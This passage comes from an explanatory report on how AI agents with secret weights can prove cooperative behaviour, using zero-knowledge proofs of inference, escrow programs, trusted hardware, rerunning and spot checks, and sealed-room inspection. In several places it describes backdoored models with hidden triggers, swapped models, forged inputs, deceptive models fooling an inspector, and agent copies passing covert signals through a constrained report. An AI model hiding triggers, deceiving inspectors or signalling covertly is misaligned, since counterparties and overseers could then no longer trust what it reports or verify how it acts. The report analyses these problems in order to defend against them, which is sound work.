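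*FairZK* can handle larger networks because it proves a different kind of bound. It calculates a limit on a model's unfairness from the weights and some summary information about the inputs, and can prove that limit for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The calculation uses the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Bounds that rely on such norms can become very loose in deep networks. If each of ten layers could at most double the difference between two inputs, the bound would allow that difference to grow by a factor of 1,024, even if the actual network never came close to that. Zhong and colleagues regard *FairZK*'s guarantee as weaker than theirs.

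Loose bounds, rather than proving time, seem to keep these methods from working on language models. PANDA's running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. A version of its largest ReLU network ten times as deep and ten times as wide would have about four billion parameters and take 100,000 times as long, or about 260 days on one core. Many cores or GPUs could shorten this a great deal. But CROWN's bounds would probably be far too loose in such a deep network, so the owner would have no certificate to prove. Splitting the region could tighten the bounds, but each piece would need its own certificate. Ten splits could produce 1,024 pieces, and proving that many certificates at PANDA's current speed for its largest ReLU network would take 64 hours.

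Where a certificate exists, a proof of it has an advantage over a verifier's verdict because the other side doesn't have to trust the verifier's code. Trusting that code would be risky, since Ladner and colleagues counted 955 wrong or unsupported answers from one unfinished tool, 94 from the tool that came fourth, and one even from the winner. PANDA's proof checks the bounds themselves, so a bug in the owner's search can't make a false bound pass. Rounding remains a weakness, because Zhong and colleagues have only experimental evidence that it doesn't invalidate the certificates. They report that a rival system, Azkaban, can guarantee that it doesn't, but its proofs are slower and larger.

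### Hidden behaviour that no test will find

The password example is a simple backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can give any classifier a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will detect.

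A conditional cooperator therefore can't make up for what the 3/n bound leaves out by choosing random challenges more cleverly. The owner may not be responsible for a hidden trigger, since a company that bought its model could honestly prove a perfect score without knowing that the seller held one.

The theorem is more limited when the tester can read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues describe backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data, but only for particular training algorithms, which aren't used to produce today's language models. The developer also has to tamper with the random numbers used in training. A proof of training that takes these numbers from a public source, as ZkAudit's does, would prevent that.

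The theorem also does not rule out certificates. A valid certificate for a region excludes every trigger in that region, however well hidden. But for the training algorithms in question, if a fast verifier could regularly certify honest models in regions where a backdoored model would have a trigger, it could be used to tell the two kinds of model apart, which is infeasible by the theorem. A fast verifier must therefore usually fail to certify honest models in those regions too, and their owners would need another way to show that the models are honest, such as a proof of training.

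### Defining cooperation

All these methods need an exact description of which inputs the claim covers and which outputs count as cooperating. Both are easy to specify in a matrix game, where the input is four payoffs and some fixed wording and the output is one word, but hard to specify in an open-ended negotiation.

The sentence classifiers in the competition illustrate the problem with inputs. One recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated variations with the same meaning, some by adding typing errors or changing words and others by having a language model rewrite the sentence. They turned each variation into a list of 30 numbers and took the smallest box containing all the lists. The claim is that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box.

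α,β-CROWN refuted 61% of these claims, although the designers had trained the classifiers specifically to do well on such boxes. Some of the failures may not matter, because a point in the box needn't correspond to any real sentence. On the other hand, a rewording that nobody thought of can fall outside the box, where the claim doesn't apply. For a contract, the box might even include a sentence with the opposite meaning, since adding "not" changes very few words. The certificate also covers only the small classifier and leaves out the language model that turned the sentences into numbers.

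A condition on a model's outputs can also fail to capture what the parties intended. Suppose an agent agrees to lend 100 GPU-hours to another agent by Friday. A program can easily check whether at least 100 hours arrived in time, but the lender could satisfy this condition by supplying the hours in one-minute fragments, which would be useless for training a model. If the two sides added a minimum length, the lender could still supply the hours on machines with too little memory. A court can fill similar gaps in contracts between people by asking what the parties intended, but a proof can only use the condition as written.

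Better specification languages don't remove this difficulty. In 2026 the competition introduced a new language, VNN-LIB 2.0, which can express claims about several networks together. Two agents could use it to write "the first model cooperates whenever the second does", but they would still have to define "cooperates".

They could leave the definition to a public AI judge and claim that the judge would approve every reply in the region. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark with a similar structure, in which one network generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The tools verify the two as a single network. For agents, the certificate would be even harder to find because it would have to cover the judge as well.

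A more practical option is to let the agents negotiate freely but have each end with one choice from a fixed list, such as "pay 40 now" or "refuse". The condition on the output is then as exact as in a matrix game. But the input is still the entire conversation, and no verifier can yet cover every conversation a language model might have. The other side would therefore have to rely on random challenges for the input and accept the risk that these miss a trigger.

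## Does a proof about a model say anything about the agent that acts?

Suppose a company owns two models and proves that the first cooperates in 98 of 100 games drawn by a public lottery. It then has the second model, which never played those games, do the negotiating. The proof is valid, but it is about a different model from the one the other side is dealing with.

A draft published through the internet standards body IETF (2026) uses the term "model masquerading" for cases such as an operator swapping an audited model for a cheaper one with weaker safety properties. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) treat the company that hosts an agent as the main adversary, because it can replace the model, alter its inputs or write the agent's messages itself. They cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

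A proof of inference for the actual negotiation closes part of this gap. The company proves that the model behind the weight commitment C both passed the test and wrote today's message. It can't prove the latter if a different model wrote the message. But the company can still send the message and then do something other than what it says.

### Inspecting the machine

The other side could try to find out directly which program is running. An inspector could attach a debugger or an electronic probe to the processor, copy its memory and work out what the program does. This might be feasible for a small program on one chip, but a large model runs on many chips at once. The copy would also contain the secret weights, and it would cover only what was running during the inspection.

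Audited logs could reveal less. The owner records the computation, and an inspector can arrive at any time to check the records against the agreed program and the agent's visible behaviour. This can show that the agreed program ran, but it can't rule out that other programs ran too. An inspector who knows how much computing power the owner has could require the owner to use any spare capacity on puzzles that are hard to solve and easy to check. If the owner has 100 units and the program needs 60, the puzzles would take up the other 40. But an owner with a faster way to run the program, or with hardware the inspector doesn't know about, would still have capacity left over.

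The two sides could instead build a new agent together, on neutral ground where both can watch, and let it act for both. They would have to agree on its goals and give it control of whatever is at stake, since each side could otherwise act on its own. Alternatively, they could exchange hostages or deposits that a defector would lose. Then it matters less which program is running, because the payoffs have changed and the game may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

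### What a proof has to tie together

Suppose two agents each hold a digital asset worth $1,000 to the agent's own owner and $3,000 to the other agent's owner. Each agent can send its asset or keep it. If both send, each owner ends up with $3,000. If both keep, each ends up with $1,000. If only one sends, its owner ends up with nothing and the other owner ends up with $4,000. The agents therefore face a prisoner's dilemma.

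The first agent's owner has proved that its model nearly always answers "send" when it reads a description of such a trade. In the real trade, the owner adds the hidden line "The other side has already cheated on this deal" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before anything else. The weights are the ones that passed the test, and the test result was correct, but the test input didn't include that line. With the line added, the model answers "keep" because it has been told that the other side cheated.

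The owner can rule this out without revealing the prompt by committing to the prompt as well as the weights. It then proves this:

I know weights w and a prompt p that match the commitments C_w and C_p, and f(w, p, x, r) = y.

Here x is everything the agent read during the deal, r is the random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) and y is the decision. If the test used the same C_w and C_p, any hidden line was also there during the test and should have affected the score. But the statement doesn't cover where x came from, who chose r, when the model ran or what the agent did afterwards. The table shows how each omission could undermine the prediction that the agent will send its asset.

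| Left out of the proof | What the owner can do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Test one model and use another |
| System prompt and surrounding code | Add a hidden line, or write code that changes the model's "send" to "keep" |
| Inputs and tool results | Show the model a forged report that the other asset is worthless |
| Random seed | Rerun the model until it gives the answer the owner wants |
| Time of the run | Present a proof from an earlier trade on the same terms |
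| Action carried out | Keep the asset after the model has answered "send" |

To prevent the reuse of old proofs, the verifier can issue a fresh random number for each deal and keep a list of the numbers already used. *Toward cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) points out that the proof itself has to cover this number. Otherwise, a cheat could attach a new number to an old proof.

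Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also show why the last row of the table is the hardest to address. A proof can establish that a request satisfies a policy, but the agent may then carry out a different request. The prover makes the proof from a written copy of the request before the agent acts, so the proof can't control what the agent does next. They conclude that preventing this requires a trusted mechanism that operates when the agent acts.

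*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes a single record that links an action's authorisation, effect and history. But as *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) notes, the record comes from a recorder that everyone has to trust, and it involves no zero-knowledge proof.

### Making the action depend on the proof

An escrow program is a program outside both sides' control that carries out an action only if a valid proof comes with it. In the asset trade, it could work like this:

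1. Each owner registers its C_w and C_p with the escrow program and hands over its asset.
2. The program issues a fresh random number, which fixes both models' random seeds.
3. The agents negotiate, and each model makes its decision.
4. Each owner submits the decision with a proof of inference that covers the two commitments, the messages exchanged and the random number.
5. The program checks the proofs, and sends an asset to the other side only if a valid proof shows that the model decided to send it.

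An owner can no longer test one model and act through another, because the other model's decision would have no valid proof. But an owner whose model decided to send the asset can still defect by submitting nothing, if the program then returns it. Grigor and colleagues' system has the same limitation, since a host can delay or withhold an agent's outputs.

The escrow program therefore needs a rule for when an owner submits no proof. It could send that owner's asset to the other side anyway, which would be harsh if the owner's prover had crashed. Or it could cancel both transfers unless both sides send, but a program that can do this may be able to secure the trade without any proofs.

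Payments are a natural use for escrow programs. x402 is a protocol that lets software agents pay for online services. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that x402 doesn't tie the payment to the work, so a dishonest provider can take the money and return the wrong result or nothing. The post describes an escrow design that settles the payment only with a valid proof, and reports its running costs on Base Sepolia, a test blockchain.

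A blockchain suits an escrow program because no single party controls it. But many computers have to check every proof the program accepts, which is impractical for proofs as large and slow to check as Sable's. Until somebody finishes a much shorter proof of the kind Solberg plans, an escrow program for a large model would probably have to run on a server that both sides trust.

The escrow program also has to be the only way to carry out the action. An owner who keeps a second key to an asset can move it without any proof. Gopalakrishna makes the same point about company software, which has to refuse by default any controlled action that arrives without a proof.

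### Proving the whole run

Before making its decision, an agent might look up prices, query a bank and run some code. A proof of the final answer takes the results of these steps as given. The owner could therefore forge a reply from the bank that says the other side's account is empty.

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves the agent's whole transcript at once, including the model's requests to tools. Each tool's reply needs its own proof. If the reply came from a website or a bank, zkTLS proves that a particular server sent it over an encrypted connection. If the tool is a program that the provider runs itself, a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) can prove that the program ran correctly. zkAgent combines all these proofs into one.

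Wang and colleagues generated a proof of a real run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and checked it in 0.28 seconds. They haven't shown comparable speeds for a model with tens of billions of parameters. Sable can handle such a model, but a proof of inference alone covers only the text of a tool's reply, not where it came from.

zkTLS proves who sent a reply, but the reply can still be false. If the model is free to read any website, its owner can publish a false report on a site of its own and let the model find it there. The proof would be valid, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on which sources their agents may use.

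### An identity based on code

Agents commonly identify themselves with digital signatures, but whoever holds the secret key can use it with any program. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an identity that depends on the program itself. An agent's ID combines separate fingerprints of its program and its configuration (including its behavioural rules) with its user's identity and a readable name. The user registers this ID on a blockchain, where anyone can look it up.

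At each turn of a conversation, a zkVM proves that the registered program processed the input correctly. Each proof also includes a check of the previous one, so the owner can't rearrange the turns or leave one out of the middle. On an Apple M1 computer, proving took 15 seconds for the user's identity, 31 seconds for the configuration and 38 to 40 seconds for each turn. Checking took less than a tenth of a second, but the proof grew by about 250 kilobytes with every step.

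The registered program is only the code around the model. The model is a remote service, and zkTLS shows only that the service sent the reply. The company that runs the service could change the weights without changing the agent's ID. Binding Agent ID could therefore complement a proof of inference, which covers the weights but usually leaves out the surrounding code.

Grigor and colleagues also trust the model's provider in VeriTrade, their experimental trading agent. VeriTrade's identity document names the model and gives fingerprints of the code that writes its prompts and reads its replies. A third party, called a notary, joins the encrypted connection to the model's server and signs a fingerprint of the exchange, but can't read the exchange itself. An authenticated trading decision takes 5.8 seconds on average, which is much faster than with a zkVM. But the system can't prevent a host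 from replaying old proofs or choosing which decisions to show.

### The source-integrity gap

Binding Agent ID also has a weakness in how it identifies the user. It proves that the face submitted as a camera capture is similar enough to a stored one, while keeping the data for both secret. But it doesn't prove that the submitted face came from a camera. Someone who controls the computer and has the stored data could submit that data as the capture, and the two would match perfectly.

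Gopalakrishna calls this kind of problem the source-integrity gap. A proof is about the value that the prover committed to, which may differ from the value in the official record. The problem arises in Gopalakrishna's own system, in which agents prove facts about their data to each other. In the main example, an agent proves that a client's order is within a limit of $10 million, without revealing that it is for $7.35 million. With v as the order in cents, the agent proves that two hidden numbers both lie between 0 and about 4.3 billion (2³² − 1):

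v = 735,000,000 and 1,000,000,000 − v = 265,000,000.

For an order of $12.5 million, the second number would be negative, and modular arithmetic would turn it into a positive number far above the range. The verifier computes the commitment to the second number from the commitment to v, so the prover can't substitute an unrelated number.

Gopalakrishna reports that such a proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to check on one processor core, and is 608 bytes long. These figures appear to be for a single range check, so proving a limit, which needs two checks, may take about twice as long. That is still thousands of times faster than a proof of inference, because it covers one number instead of a whole network, but it doesn't prove anything about either agent's weights.

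Each proof is tied to one order, one pair of agents, one version of the rule and a fresh random number. In Gopalakrishna's tests, the system rejected altered proofs and proofs reused for another order. But a dishonest agent can commit to $7.35 million for a $12.5 million order and still produce a valid proof.

The simplest remedy is to place the prover next to the official record and have the record's keeper sign the commitment. Gopalakrishna also proposes running the prover in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that signs a report of which code it is running. The report includes a hash of the commitment, the rule, the order and the random number, and the proof depends on a hash of the report, so a cheat can't replace one without the other. Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a stand-in for the hardware, whose secret key anyone can work out. With real hardware, the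 report would show which code read the value, but the surrounding computer could still have given that code a false value. To prevent this, the sealed code would need its own encrypted connection to the official record.

A proof about weights similarly doesn't show that the agent uses the committed weights, but a signature is less helpful here. A bank can vouch for the size of an order, but usually only the owner knows which model its agent is running, and the other side doesn't trust the owner.

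### Actions that no program controls

These remedies work best when the other side, or a program both sides trust, can refuse an action that lacks a proof. Payments from an escrow account and transfers on a blockchain meet this condition, and signed messages can too. For example, a supplier could agree to treat an order as valid only if it comes with a proof that the buyer's registered model wrote it.

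Many ways of breaking an agreement don't pass through such a checkpoint. Suppose two companies' agents agree to exchange data, and each company promises not to train a competing model on what it receives. An escrow program can control the exchange, but once a company has the data, it can train on that data without going through the program. A valid proof that the company's agent decided to keep the promise doesn't prevent the company from doing this.

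The owner can also replace the model after the proof is made, so a proof about today's weights doesn't show which model will carry out a promise to deliver something next month. An escrow program can refuse any new weight commitment until the deal is complete, which ties the owner to the old model for every action the program controls. Binding Agent ID takes a weaker approach and records each registered change with a timestamp, so the other side can check for changes before it acts. If the owner changes the agent's program without registering the change, the other side will find out only when the agent next has to provide a proof.

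## Could other techniques give the same assurance for less?

Generating a proof of inference takes tens of times as long as generating the output it covers, and the proof can only establish claims that both sides can state exactly. An agent could also use five other techniques to learn something about another agent's hidden model. The table compares them from the point of view of the side that wants the assurance.

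| Technique | What it sees of the weights | Whom it has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Nothing beyond the outputs | The chip maker, and anyone who can physically reach the machine | Usually 1–40% more computing |
| Running the model again | All of them | Nobody, if it does the checking itself | One extra pass over the text |
| Random spot checks | Those that each check opens | Nobody, but some cheating will go unnoticed | Milliseconds and a few megabytes |
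| Computing on encrypted weights | One bit per test | Nobody | Far more than ordinary computing |
| Sealed room | One word | Whoever builds and runs the room | Running both agents during the inspection |

### Chips that report what they are running

A trusted execution environment keeps a program and its data in encrypted memory that the machine's own operating system can't read. For large models, Intel's version protects the main processor, and Nvidia's extends the protection to the GPUs and the connections between them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what is running inside:

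1. When the protected program starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The processor signs this fingerprint with a key that the outsider can trace back to the manufacturer, and the GPU signs a report about itself.
3. The outsider checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.
4. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only if the whole chain of signatures is valid.

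The fingerprint covers the software present at launch, but a program usually loads the weights later, so they need a separate check. Two owners could agree on a public program that hashes the weights, compares the result with the weight commitment and signs each reply with a key that never leaves the protected memory. The other side would then know that the committed model produced the reply, as it would from a proof of inference. The model could keep its normal floating-point arithmetic, so the owners would not need a quantised version.

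Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, found that protection slowed a well-configured system with Nvidia's B200 GPUs by about 1–3%, and one with standard software by 30–40%. The extra time goes into communication, because encrypting each instruction from the processor to the GPU adds about 12 microseconds. In a test program that sent 181 instructions at each step, protection made a step take 2.41 times as long. Bundling the instructions reduced this to 1.04 times.

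Figures for the older H100 GPU vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports losses of 4–8%. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), output fell by 15% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 17% for one with 30 billion. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed.) *Confidential LLM Inference* also found that the loss shrinks as the GPU handles more text at once, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same for the newer H200. The loss should therefore be relatively large for an agent in a single negotiation. But even a 40% loss would add only about half a cent to the ten-message negotiation described earlier, for which Sable's proofs cost 64 cents.

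The same hardware could attest to how a developer trained a model. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the hardware's protection slowed training on eight GPUs by 10–13%, far less than a proof of training would.

This assurance depends on the signing keys staying secret. In 2025, as SecurityWeek reported, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's environments by attaching a device to a server's memory. The stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's GPU protection. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple. Intel (2025) responded that its technology's protections do not cover physical attacks of this type.

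Physical attacks are a greater concern for agents than for most cloud customers, who rent machines from companies that have little reason to attack them. An agent's owner may keep the machine in its own building and have a strong reason to cheat. With a stolen key, the owner could sign a report that the honest model is running while a different model negotiates. The two sides could instead use a data centre that neither controls, but both would then have to trust its operator, and an attack there could expose the weights.

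Model size is another limit. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting on verifying AI development, notes that current environments are usually unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes. Eight B200 GPUs together have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, so a model of that size has to run on several servers. Asad and Grunseid expect protection to be harder across several servers, but they didn't measure it.

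### Running the model again

A checker that has the weights can run the model on the same input and compare the outputs. The rounding effects described earlier can make even an honest owner's output differ from the checker's. In a mixture-of-experts model, other requests on the server can also affect which experts a token passes through. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a 235-billion-parameter model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies, even though it always chose its most likely token.

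Token-DiFR measures how far each token's score falls below that of the token the checker would have chosen. Many systems choose tokens by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the owner and the checker use the same random seed, they add the same numbers, and only rounding can make an honest owner's choice differ. Suppose the checker's totals are 2.50 for "accept", 2.49 for "refuse" and 0.40 for "wait". An honest owner might get 2.51 for "refuse" and choose that. In the checker's totals, "refuse" is only 0.01 below "accept", a gap that rounding can easily explain. A reply of "wait" would be 2.10 below, which is too much for rounding to explain.

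More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the experiments. Token-DiFR distinguished a model from a version with 4-bit weights by averaging the gaps over 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Smaller changes took more text to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for lower precision in the model's stored record of the conversation. For one model, the basic method couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of sampling when the honest runs came from different types of GPU.

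A single false word hardly changes an average over thousands of tokens, so the average is a poor test of a one-word decision. The checker would have to examine the gap for the decisive word separately. The owner could then fake the decision only when the two options were almost tied.

Other methods compare values from inside the network. Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, has the owner send a compressed version of these values and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. An earlier system, TOPLOC, sends the 128 largest values from the last hidden layer. In Karvonen and colleagues' hardest comparison, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to match the accuracy Activation-DiFR reached with 7.25. But neither method shows that the model chose the words. An owner could write "defect" itself, run the agreed model over that text and send the genuine internal values.

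Checking a reply by running the model again takes little compute. With Token-DiFR, the owner does no extra work, and the checker can process a finished reply three to five times faster than the model wrote it. However, the checker needs the weights. If both agents use published models, rerunning the model is probably the best technique available. If the weights are secret, the owner has to give them to a checker that both sides trust, or to a checking program running in a trusted execution environment.

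### Spot checks along a random path

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only a few steps of the computation. The model's owner first commits to the weights. For each reply, the owner also commits to the trace, which is the list of values of all the network's neurons. The checker then picks a random output neuron, a random neuron that feeds into it, and so on back to the input. For each chosen neuron, the owner opens the commitments to its value, inputs and weights, and the checker recomputes the value.

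For Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while proving a run with zkLLM on the same computer took 388 seconds. The checker took 12 milliseconds and had to receive about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

The method works well against an owner that runs another model and submits that model's real trace. Anchuri and colleagues tested this with the basic and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weights differ by only about 5%, and found a difference on every path they tested. They also tried to forge traces by adjusting the values until they gave the desired output. None of about 3.5 million path checks came close to accepting a forgery.

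A more careful cheater could run the right model, change one neuron's value and compute everything after it honestly. A large enough change might turn "cooperate" into "defect". In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a random path would have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through the altered one. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave full protection for language models as an open problem. They say their analysis extends to models with only two possible answers, but the same attack seems to work there too.

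The checker would need about 12,300 paths to catch the cheat 95% of the time. Those paths would on average pass through 95% of the neurons in the layer, and the owner would have to open the weights of every neuron they pass through. A reliable check for this kind of cheating would therefore reveal almost everything the owner wanted to hide. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the path checks in zero knowledge, which should still be faster than proving the whole network, but they haven't built this yet.

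They also point out that a heavy penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. In the asset trade from the previous section, defecting on a cooperator gains an extra $1,000. If the checker catches one cheat in 4,096, the owner would have to risk a deposit of about $4.1 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. Few owners would tie up that much money for such a small trade.

### Testing weights under encryption

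Fully homomorphic encryption lets someone compute with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a very simple version, A encrypts numbers by adding a secret 40 to each, so 3 becomes 43 and 5 becomes 45. B can add these to get 88 without knowing the original numbers, and A can subtract 80 to find the true sum, 8. Real schemes are far more secure and also allow multiplication, which together with addition is enough to run any program with a fixed number of steps.

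In a protocol from 2017, agent B uses this kind of encryption to test agent A's code:

1. A encrypts its code, or its weights, and sends the result to B.
2. B runs a test on the encrypted code. The test outputs 1 if A looks trustworthy and 0 if it doesn't, and signs this answer with B's secret signing key. The answer and signature stay encrypted, so B can't read them.
3. B sends the encrypted answer to A.
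4. A decrypts it, checks that it contains only a 0 or a 1 with a signature, and sends it back.
5. B checks the signature. A doesn't have B's signing key, so it can't have changed the answer.

The protocol needs additional safeguards. As with proofs, the signature should cover a fresh random number so that A can't reuse an old answer. Some signature schemes allow many valid signatures for one message, and B's test could leak parts of A's code through its choice of signature, so A should insist on a scheme that allows only one. B also has to mask the encrypted result, because A holds the decryption key and might otherwise learn something about the test or even the signing key. Finally, B's test should check that the encrypted weights match A's weight commitment, although B still needs evidence that A acts with those weights.

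A more serious flaw remains even with these safeguards. A sees a signed 0 or 1 but can't tell which question it answers, so B could replace the trustworthiness test with "does A give in to a threat of size 600?" without A noticing. B can keep the encrypted code and run as many tests as it likes, although it needs A to decrypt each answer. A can therefore limit how many bits it reveals, but can't control what they are about.

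If A and B have agreed on a test, A can prove the result itself, without encrypted computing, rather than demand a zero-knowledge proof that B ran the test. This would probably also take much less computation. Homomorphic encryption was prohibitively slow for this purpose in 2017 and is still far slower than ordinary computing, and a useful test might have to run a large model many times.

### Copies in a sealed room

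The agents could inspect each other directly on a machine that both sides trust. The economist Robin Hanson describes such an arrangement, which he calls "spur safes", in *The Age of Em* (2016). Each side puts a copy of its agent into a sealed computer, along with the proposed contract. The copies may study each other's code for hours. Each then sends its owner one of three reports: enter the contract, don't enter it, or maybe. The computer deletes everything else.

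The copies can investigate matters that nobody could turn into an exact statement, such as whether the other agent seems honest. They can try out offers, ask follow-up questions and look inside the other model to explain a suspicious answer. But a model built to deceive might fool the copy that inspects it. The owner would then receive a confident "enter into the contract" and have no record of the inspection to review.

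A report chosen from three options can carry at most about 1.6 bits of information. To keep to this limit, the room has to control everything else that leaves it. For example, a copy could convey more information by choosing when to report, so the room should release both reports at a fixed time. The room has the same flaw as the encrypted test, because a copy can use its report to answer a question that has nothing to do with the contract. A and its copy could agree beforehand that "maybe" means "B gives in to small threats".

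Whoever controls the room could also steal both models or forge the reports. A trusted execution environment could serve as the room, but it would have the weaknesses described above. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for agreements between countries, in which a data centre verified by both sides runs computations without exposing either side's secrets. They think countries could verify compliance with rules about AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That effort may be worthwhile for a treaty, but it is far too much for an ordinary contract between two companies.

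### Training a verifier to ask the questions

An inspection in a sealed room can be no more reliable than the inspector. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies how to train an inspector. A trusted but weaker network (the verifier) exchanges messages with a stronger, untrusted one (the prover), then accepts or rejects a claim. In the paper's main example, the claim is that a piece of code does what a plain-language description asks for. The description has no exact specification, so the verifier learns how to question the prover from examples labelled right or wrong.

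These labelled examples replace the cryptographic guarantee. The soundness error of a zero-knowledge proof limits the chance that any prover can get a false claim accepted, even one using a trick nobody has thought of (provided the cryptographic assumptions hold). A trained verifier has only a record of how often it was wrong. Hammond and Adam-Day consider training it to reduce either its average error or its worst error on any example. A low average error gives little assurance when a prover can search for the rare case that fools the verifier. The worst error is closer to what soundness requires, but training can measure it only on the available examples.

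Hammond and Adam-Day also give versions of their protocols that allow for zero-knowledge proofs. To use one of these for cooperation, researchers would need to train the verifier on many models already known to be cooperators or defectors. The verifier might be good at recognising familiar kinds of defector, but it could easily miss a model trained specifically to get past it.

### Who chooses the question

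In a zero-knowledge proof, both sides agree on a public statement before A proves it. A can therefore check that the statement is about cooperation and doesn't involve how large a threat would make it give in. If B asks for a proof about threats, A can refuse.

Encrypted computation and the sealed room let B ask a secret question. This helps B, because A's owner can't train a model to pass a test the owner knows nothing about. Auditors want this secrecy too. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions work by OpenMined on audits in which the developer keeps its model private and the auditor keeps its tests private. But if A accepts a secret question, it has to trust B to ask about cooperation, when neither side has yet shown that it deserves trust.

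As a compromise, the two sides could agree on a public program to run inside a trusted execution environment. The program would accept test games that B keeps secret from A, reject any that don't fit an agreed format, and report only how often A's model cooperated. The format would have to be narrow enough that B couldn't disguise a threat as a game, and broad enough that A's owner couldn't prepare the model for every possible game.

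## Can such proofs make cooperation stable in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma?

The three conditional cooperators from the first section all depend on the other program's text. The equality test compares it with its own text, FairBot proves things about it, and the simulating program runs it. An agent with secret weights can't share its text, but its owner can supply proofs, and each of the three designs has a counterpart that needs only those proofs. Nobody seems to have published these counterparts, so the constructions and calculations in this section are derived from the original programs, except for results credited to named papers. They assume that the committed model makes the decision, for example because an escrow program accepts decisions from no other model, and they use the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

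### Comparing fingerprints

The equality test is the easiest to rebuild. The owners publish their weight commitments, and each agent cooperates if they match. Neither owner needs a proof of how the other agent behaves, because each can run its own copy of the same model to find out. The system prompts must also match, since otherwise one owner could tell its copy to defect.

Commitments that hide the weights contain random numbers, so two copies of one model normally have different commitments. *Speranza* (2023), a system for signing software, uses a zero-knowledge proof that two commitments hide the same message. This kind of commitment has the form gᵐ × hʳ, where m is the message and r is a random number. For example, if g = 2, h = 3 and the arithmetic is modulo 23, the message 4 gives 2⁴ × 3² = 6 when r is 2, and 2⁴ × 3³ = 18 when r is 3. Dividing 18 by 6 gives 3, which is a power of h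 alone. If the messages differed, the result would also contain a power of g, and with a large enough modulus nobody could express it as a power of h alone.

The prover must know both random numbers. A developer that supplied the same model to two companies could do this by committing to each copy and proving that the two commitments match. The test still fails for any two models that aren't copies.

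### Two models that name each other

Suppose two owners have different models, and each is satisfied that the other's is safe to deal with. Each could try to include the fingerprint of the other's model file in its own, with an instruction to cooperate only with that model. They can't both do this, because a file's fingerprint depends on everything in the file. Each owner would need the other's final fingerprint before finishing its own file.

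The owners could guess A's fingerprint, write the guess into B, calculate B's fingerprint, write that into A, and check whether A's fingerprint matches the guess. If fingerprints ran from 00 to 99, this would succeed about once in a hundred attempts. With the commonly used length of 256 binary digits, it would almost certainly never succeed.

A program that compares another text with its own has a similar problem, because it can't contain a complete copy of itself. LaVictoire and colleagues note that Howard and McAfee solved it by quining, a technique that lets a program reconstruct its own text from a shorter part of it. A neural network could hardly do this with billions of weights. It's simpler to keep the fingerprints out of the files and supply them when the models run:

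1. Each owner finishes its model and publishes the weight commitment.
2. A public program gives both commitments to both models as part of their input.
3. Each model makes its decision, and a proof of inference covers the input along with everything else.

However, a fingerprint only identifies a model and doesn't show how it behaves. Instead of naming models, the owners can name a property P and have each model cooperate with any model that has a valid proof of P. The definition of P then has to mention P, since a suitable partner is one that cooperates with models that have a proof of P. The owners can use the same trick again by defining P(w, d) to mean that the model with weights w cooperates with any model that has a proof of the statement described by d, and then supplying the description of P itself as d.

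### Proving what a model would do

FairBot needs a proof that the other side will cooperate. When the weights are hidden, the other side's owner has to supply that proof. Proving that B's model has cooperated in this game creates a circular dependency, because each model reads the other's proof before deciding, so each proof would have to exist before the other. Löb's theorem lets two FairBots avoid the corresponding problem because they can reason about proofs that nobody has written down. A proof of inference is less flexible because it covers a run on one definite input, which here includes the other side's proof.

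The owners can escape the circle by proving what their models would do. They agree on a fixed description of the game with one blank, and a public program later fills the blank with "verified" or "unverified". Each owner proves in advance that

f(w, "verified") = cooperate and f(w, "unverified") = defect.

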